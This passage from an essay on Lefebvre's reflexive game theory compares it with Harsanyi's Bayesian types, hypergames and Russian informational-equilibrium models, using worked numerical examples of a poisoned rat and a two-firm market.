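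Classical equilibrium leaves out the cases that interested Lefebvre. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that both players know the strategies and the payoffs. A rat that trusts its poisoner knows neither, and a theory that assumes it does will miss the poisoner's whole advantage. The theory must first describe the rat's mistaken picture of the situation, and can add payoffs afterwards. Novikov and Chkhartishvili later did this when they defined informational equilibrium, in which every real or imagined player responds best to what it expects of the others.

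According to this reply, the pictures were a component of a theory, but an incomplete one. Payoffs also let researchers ask how much depth of reasoning is useful. Novikov reports that in one class of two-person games, reasoning beyond rank two brings no further benefit, a result that could not have been derived by multiplying out brackets.

### Was it a Soviet alternative?

Lefebvre offered his theory at a Soviet military institute, as an alternative to the game theory that his colleagues there defended. The mathematician Jonathan Farley has described it as a Soviet alternative to the game theory that the American defence establishment had adopted, but game theory had Soviet supporters too.

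Soviet mathematicians were publishing on classical games before Lefebvre's first paper on reflexive games appeared in 1965. Tsetlin's *Remark on a finite-automaton game with an opponent using a mixed strategy* and Tsetlin and Krylov's *Examples of games with automata* both appeared in the proceedings of the Academy of Sciences in 1963. Rindzevičiūtė, in *The Unlikely Revolutionaries*, counts game theory among the decision sciences that developed in the Soviet Union after the Second World War.

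The strongest counterexample is Yuri Germeier's school at the Academy's Computing Center. Germeier studied hierarchical games, in which one player moves first or announces how they will respond to the other's choice. According to Novikov, Germeier published a central theorem in 1971 and a monograph in 1976, and his criterion was the maximum guaranteed result, the principle that Lefebvre's critics had defended. Anatol Rapoport translated both Lefebvre's book and Germeier's into English.

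Those close to Lefebvre sometimes presented the two theories as compatible. Smolyan wrote that the concepts of a reflexive system and reflexive control had substantially enriched game-theoretic methods for studying conflict. In *Game-theoretical modeling of confrontation between the parties based on the reflexive control*, Vasiliev, Kazakov and Tarakanov combined the two theories in a model from a Russian air force academy. They used it to identify when a side should begin reflexive control and to find the optimal strategy for it, then applied the result to assigning weapons to targets.

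Lepsky and Chotikul also tie the theory to its country's culture. Lepsky credits Russian culture and the weak influence of behaviourism on Soviet science, while Chotikul points to a long Russian preoccupation with control, secrecy and deception. These conditions may help explain why Soviet officers took up reflexive control, but they don't explain why Lefebvre favoured it over guaranteed results, because the colleagues who disagreed with him worked under the same conditions.

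## How does Lefebvre's work compare with later theories of beliefs about beliefs?

Game theorists now mostly analyse beliefs about beliefs with a method that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1967 and 1968. Lefebvre published his first paper on reflexive games earlier, in 1965. How much that lead matters depends on whether the question is who first noticed nested guessing, who first had a notation for it, or who first worked out what people who guess this way will do.

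### The question of priority

Nested guessing was a familiar idea long before 1965. Morgenstern discussed Holmes and Moriarty in a 1928 book on economic forecasting, before he and von Neumann turned the story into a game. In 1936 John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers pick the prettiest faces and win by coming closest to the average choice. A shrewd reader tries to guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be, and Keynes believed some people went further. In 1960 Thomas Schelling described a householder and a burglar who meet at night, both armed. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other expects to be shot.

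Novikov writes that Lefebvre's 1965 paper appeared two years before Harsanyi's games, and that "Algebra of Conflict" (1968) came before Robert Aumann's 1976 work on common knowledge. These claims need checking, because Novikov belongs to the Russian tradition that grew out of Lefebvre's work, and he used language models to collect material for his survey.

Lefebvre published two years before Harsanyi, but the two men reached the subject at about the same time. In footnotes to *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) says he presented a first version at a Princeton conference in April 1965 and that the journal received the manuscript that June. Chotikul traces Lefebvre's ideas to 1963, but as a proposal inside a military institute.

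The comparison with Aumann's work on common knowledge is weaker. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis had already defined the notion in 1969, a year after "Algebra of Conflict". Lefebvre's algebra doesn't express it, because a reflexive polynomial has finite depth after any finite number of rounds. Even an endless polynomial would only list pictures, without recording whether they agree.

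Harsanyi also had a notation for nested beliefs. A player's first-order expectation was a set of probabilities for the opponent's possible payoffs, the second-order expectation was a set of probabilities for the opponent's first-order expectations, and so on. He presented it mainly to show how cumbersome it was. His notation has no counterpart to Lefebvre's awareness operator, which is the best candidate for something Lefebvre did first.

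### Harsanyi's types

Harsanyi studied games whose players don't know each other's payoffs. Two competing firms, for example, may not know each other's costs, which leads to an endless series of expectations about expectations.

He avoided this regress by gathering everything a player privately knows into one description, the player's type. He then imagined a lottery that assigns the types before play begins. Each player sees only their own type, but they all know the lottery's probabilities, which economists now call the common prior.

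The sewer pipe example can illustrate the method with invented numbers. The person who leaves the food is either a poisoner or a harmless worker, and the rat either has or hasn't come across a dead rat.

| Probability | Rat has found a dead rat | Rat has not |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoner | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Harmless worker | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A rat that has found a dead rat puts the chance of a poisoner at 0.3/0.4, or 3/4. A rat that hasn't puts it at 0.2/0.6, or 1/3. Reasoning the same way, the poisoner thinks there is a 3/5 chance that he faces a rat that has found a dead rat and a 2/5 chance that he faces one that hasn't, and each rat can work out that he thinks so. The four numbers in the table therefore determine the beliefs at every level. De Vito (2022), in *Invariance and hierarchy-equivalence*, sets out the general construction, in which each type generates a complete hierarchy of beliefs whose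 levels are consistent with one another.

Adding payoffs produces a prediction. Suppose the rat gets 1 for a large safe meal, −1 for death and 0 for nibbling, while the poisoner gets 1 if the rat dies and 0 otherwise. If the poisoner lays poison, the suspicious rat expects 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2 from a large meal, so it nibbles. The other rat expects 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, so it eats the large meal. The poisoner succeeds with probability 2/5. No type can do better by acting differently, so this is a Bayesian equilibrium. A reflexive polynomial could not yield 2/5 because it contains neither probabilities nor payoffs.

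A common prior limits what players can believe, however. Lefebvre's trusting rat never considers poison. But if everyone's beliefs come from one table, and that table gives some chance that a poisoner faces a trusting rat, the rat must consider poison possible. Aumann showed how demanding the assumption is. If players share a prior, and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal.

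Harsanyi knew that people's actual beliefs might not fit together in this way. The third part of his paper covers games with "inconsistent" beliefs, and the second includes a numerical example of how to exploit an opponent's errors. He therefore addressed the subject of reflexive control, although he treated consistent beliefs as the normal case.

### Metagames and hypergames

Nigel Howard was also trying to extend game theory. From 1966 he developed metagames, in which players choose reactions instead of strategies. If two players have two strategies each, the first has four possible reactions to the second's choice, and the second has sixteen possible reactions to those. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in Howard's larger game, though not in the ordinary one. His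 players reason about each other's reactions, but they all know the real payoffs.

Hypergames, which Peter Bennett introduced in 1977, drop that assumption. Each player sees his own version of the game and believes that everyone else sees it too. Moriarty is in this position when Holmes's planted newspaper report convinces him that the boats are not sailing. A second-level hypergame adds each player's beliefs about which games the others see. Novikov cites a proof that any hypergame can be rewritten as a Bayesian game, so hypergames are more convenient but no broader in scope.

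### Reflexive games with payoffs

In 2003 Novikov and Alexander Chkhartishvili, of the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow, published a book that added payoffs and a solution to reflexive games. They begin with an uncertain quantity, θ. Player 1's belief about it is θ₁, player 1's belief about player 2's belief is θ₁₂, and so on, in a tree that branches at every level. The indices start with the holder of the belief, which reverses Lefebvre's order. Players know their own beliefs, so θ₁₁ equals θ₁ and nothing corresponds to Lefebvre's separate term Txx.

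Each branch of the tree describes a real or phantom agent. Player 2 as player 1 imagines him, for example, is a phantom agent, who exists only in player 1's mind but affects what player 1 does. In an informational equilibrium, both kinds of agent choose their best response to what they expect the others to do. Novikov, Korepanov and Chkhartishvili (2018), in *Reflexion in mathematical models of decision-making*, also require that the tree contain only finitely many different agents and that agents with identical beliefs act alike. When θ is common knowledge, the informational equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

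A market with two firms, invented here, illustrates the method. The firms have no costs, and the price is 12 − x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are their outputs. A firm that believes the constant in this formula is a, and expects its rival to produce x, earns the most by producing (a − x)/2. If both firms know that the constant is 12, each produces 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16.

Now suppose firm 1 knows the number is 12 but wrongly thinks firm 2 believes it is common knowledge that the number is 6. Firm 2 in fact believes it is common knowledge that the number is 12.

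| Agent | Takes the number to be | Expects its rival to produce | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 12 | 2 | 5 |
| Firm 2 as firm 1 imagines it | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Firm 2 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Firm 1 as firm 2 imagines it | 12 | 4 | 4 |

Firm 1 expects a price of 12 − 5 − 2 = 5, but the actual price is 12 − 5 − 4 = 3. It earns 15 instead of the 25 it expected, and firm 2 earns 12 instead of 16. Unlike a reflexive polynomial, the belief tree records which number firm 1 attributes to its rival, and that number affects what firm 1 does.

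If firm 2 understood firm 1's mistake, it would produce 3.5 instead of 4. Its profit would rise from 12 to 12.25, while firm 1's would rise from 15 to 17.5, more than firm 1 would earn if both firms were fully informed. Outside zero-sum games, understanding an opponent's mistake can therefore help the opponent more than it helps the player who understands it.

The price surprised both firms, so they won't go on like this. In *Stability of information equilibrium in reflexive games*, Novikov and Chkhartishvili (2005) call an equilibrium stable only if every agent, real or phantom, observes exactly the result it expected.

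An equilibrium can be stable even when the players are mistaken about the game. In a 2013 lecture, Chkhartishvili gave an example in which two players each choose option 1 or option 2. In the game they believe they are playing, option 1 is better whatever the other does, and if both choose it they get 2 each. The real game is a prisoner's dilemma in which option 2 is better whatever the other does, but if both choose it they get only 1 each. Because both are mistaken, they choose option 1 and get 2 each, as they expected, which is more than they would get if they both knew the real game.

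In this basic model, each agent is certain of one value at every level. Since 2008 Chkhartishvili and others have also studied agents who consider several situations possible. In one example, a bus driver doesn't know whether there is a child on the road, and the child doesn't know whether a bus is coming. When the driver sounds the horn, the child learns that a bus is coming, but the driver still doesn't know whether there is a child on the road. In one version of these models, agents choose the action with the best guaranteed result across the situations they consider possible.

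### How many levels are worth having?

The choices of Holmes and Moriarty repeat as their ranks rise, which suggests a limit on useful depth. Novikov's lecture slides contain a general result of this kind. In a two-person game where each player has n options, ranks above n add no possible outcomes, provided that every choice has a single best reply and a rank-0 player chooses the option with the best guaranteed result. Even with this limit, Holmes still has to guess Moriarty's rank.

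The survey's limit of rank two concerns beliefs about an uncertain quantity, and its condition can be checked in the duopoly. Suppose the first number in the price formula might be anything from 6 to 12. The first step is to find every output a firm might choose if the two firms openly disagreed about the number, each knowing the other's view. These outputs run from 0 to 6. The second step is to find every best reply to them, using any number from 6 to 12. The replies run from (6 − 6)/2 = 0 to (12 − 0)/2 = 6, so they add no new outputs. When this happens, deeper beliefs cannot add any either. Firm 1 chose 5 because of a mistake about its rival's beliefs, but it would also choose 5 if it openly believed the number was 12 and its rival openly believed it was 9. Someone who wanted to steer the firms by shaping their beliefs would therefore have no reason to shape deeper ones.

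Other games fail this condition. In another two-firm example from the slides, firm 2 does best by copying firm 1's output, while firm 1's best output is 4θx(1 − x), where x is what it expects firm 2 to produce. Adding two levels of belief means applying the formula once more. With θ = 1 and a starting output of 0.6, the successive results are 0.96, 0.15, 0.52, 0.998 and 0.006, so two more levels can move firm 1 from nearly full output to almost none.

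Economists have found still stronger effects. In Ariel Rubinstein's email game (1989), two people gain by acting together on the right occasion, but anyone who acts alone loses. When the occasion is right, one person's computer sends a message, the other's confirms it, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. However many messages arrive, neither person acts, although they could act together if it were common knowledge that the occasion was right. Novikov also cites a result that, when the possible payoffs are varied enough, a small change in very high-order beliefs can make any action that was reasonable before the only reasonable one.

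These findings are consistent with the limit of two because they rest on different conditions. In the duopoly with price 12 − x₁ − x₂, each level halves the effect of the one below, so a doubt ten levels down has almost no effect. In the email game, one person's doubt is enough to stop the other from acting, and the effect doesn't shrink from one level to the next. Novikov lists the exact boundary between these two kinds of case as an open problem.

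Novikov concludes from experiments that people rarely reason beyond two levels, but his slides include an experiment with 108 participants that doesn't fit this conclusion. Each player asked for a sum between 11 and 20 and received it, plus a bonus for asking for exactly one less than their opponent. If asking for 20 counts as rank 0, asking for 19 as rank 1, and so on, then 52% of the participants had rank 3 or higher. This measure is indirect, since someone may ask for 17 without going through three steps of reasoning.

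### Reception in game theory

Novikov reports that economists neglected Lefebvre, but the neglect was partly mutual. In 1985 Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir published a general construction that contains every consistent hierarchy of beliefs, and Novikov acknowledges that the 2003 book on reflexive games did not discuss it. Chkhartishvili later showed how to translate reflexive games into Harsanyi's terms. A belief tree with finitely many different agents becomes a finite set of types who are certain of their beliefs and need not share a prior. Economists can therefore study the same games without reading the Russian work, so they have little technical reason to cite Lefebvre.

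The name also complicates the comparison, because Lefebvre later used "Reflexive Game Theory" for a different model. That model uses Boolean equations to predict choices within a group, as Tarasenko (2010) describes in *The Inverse Task of the Reflexive Game Theory*.

Economists also studied deception independently. Novikov considers one of their models, of the disinformation before the Normandy landings, to be almost exactly about reflexive control. He thinks reflexive control differs from economists' usual models of unverified messages mainly because its targets accept what they hear without asking why the sender said it. That is a serious limitation for a theory of opponents who think about each other.

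Chkhartishvili's lecture describes an agent who suspects that a message is meant to make him do what suits the sender, and who asks whether doing so would suit him too. The sender therefore announces in advance which message goes with each situation, then learns the situation and sends the corresponding message. Economists study much the same arrangement under the name "information design".
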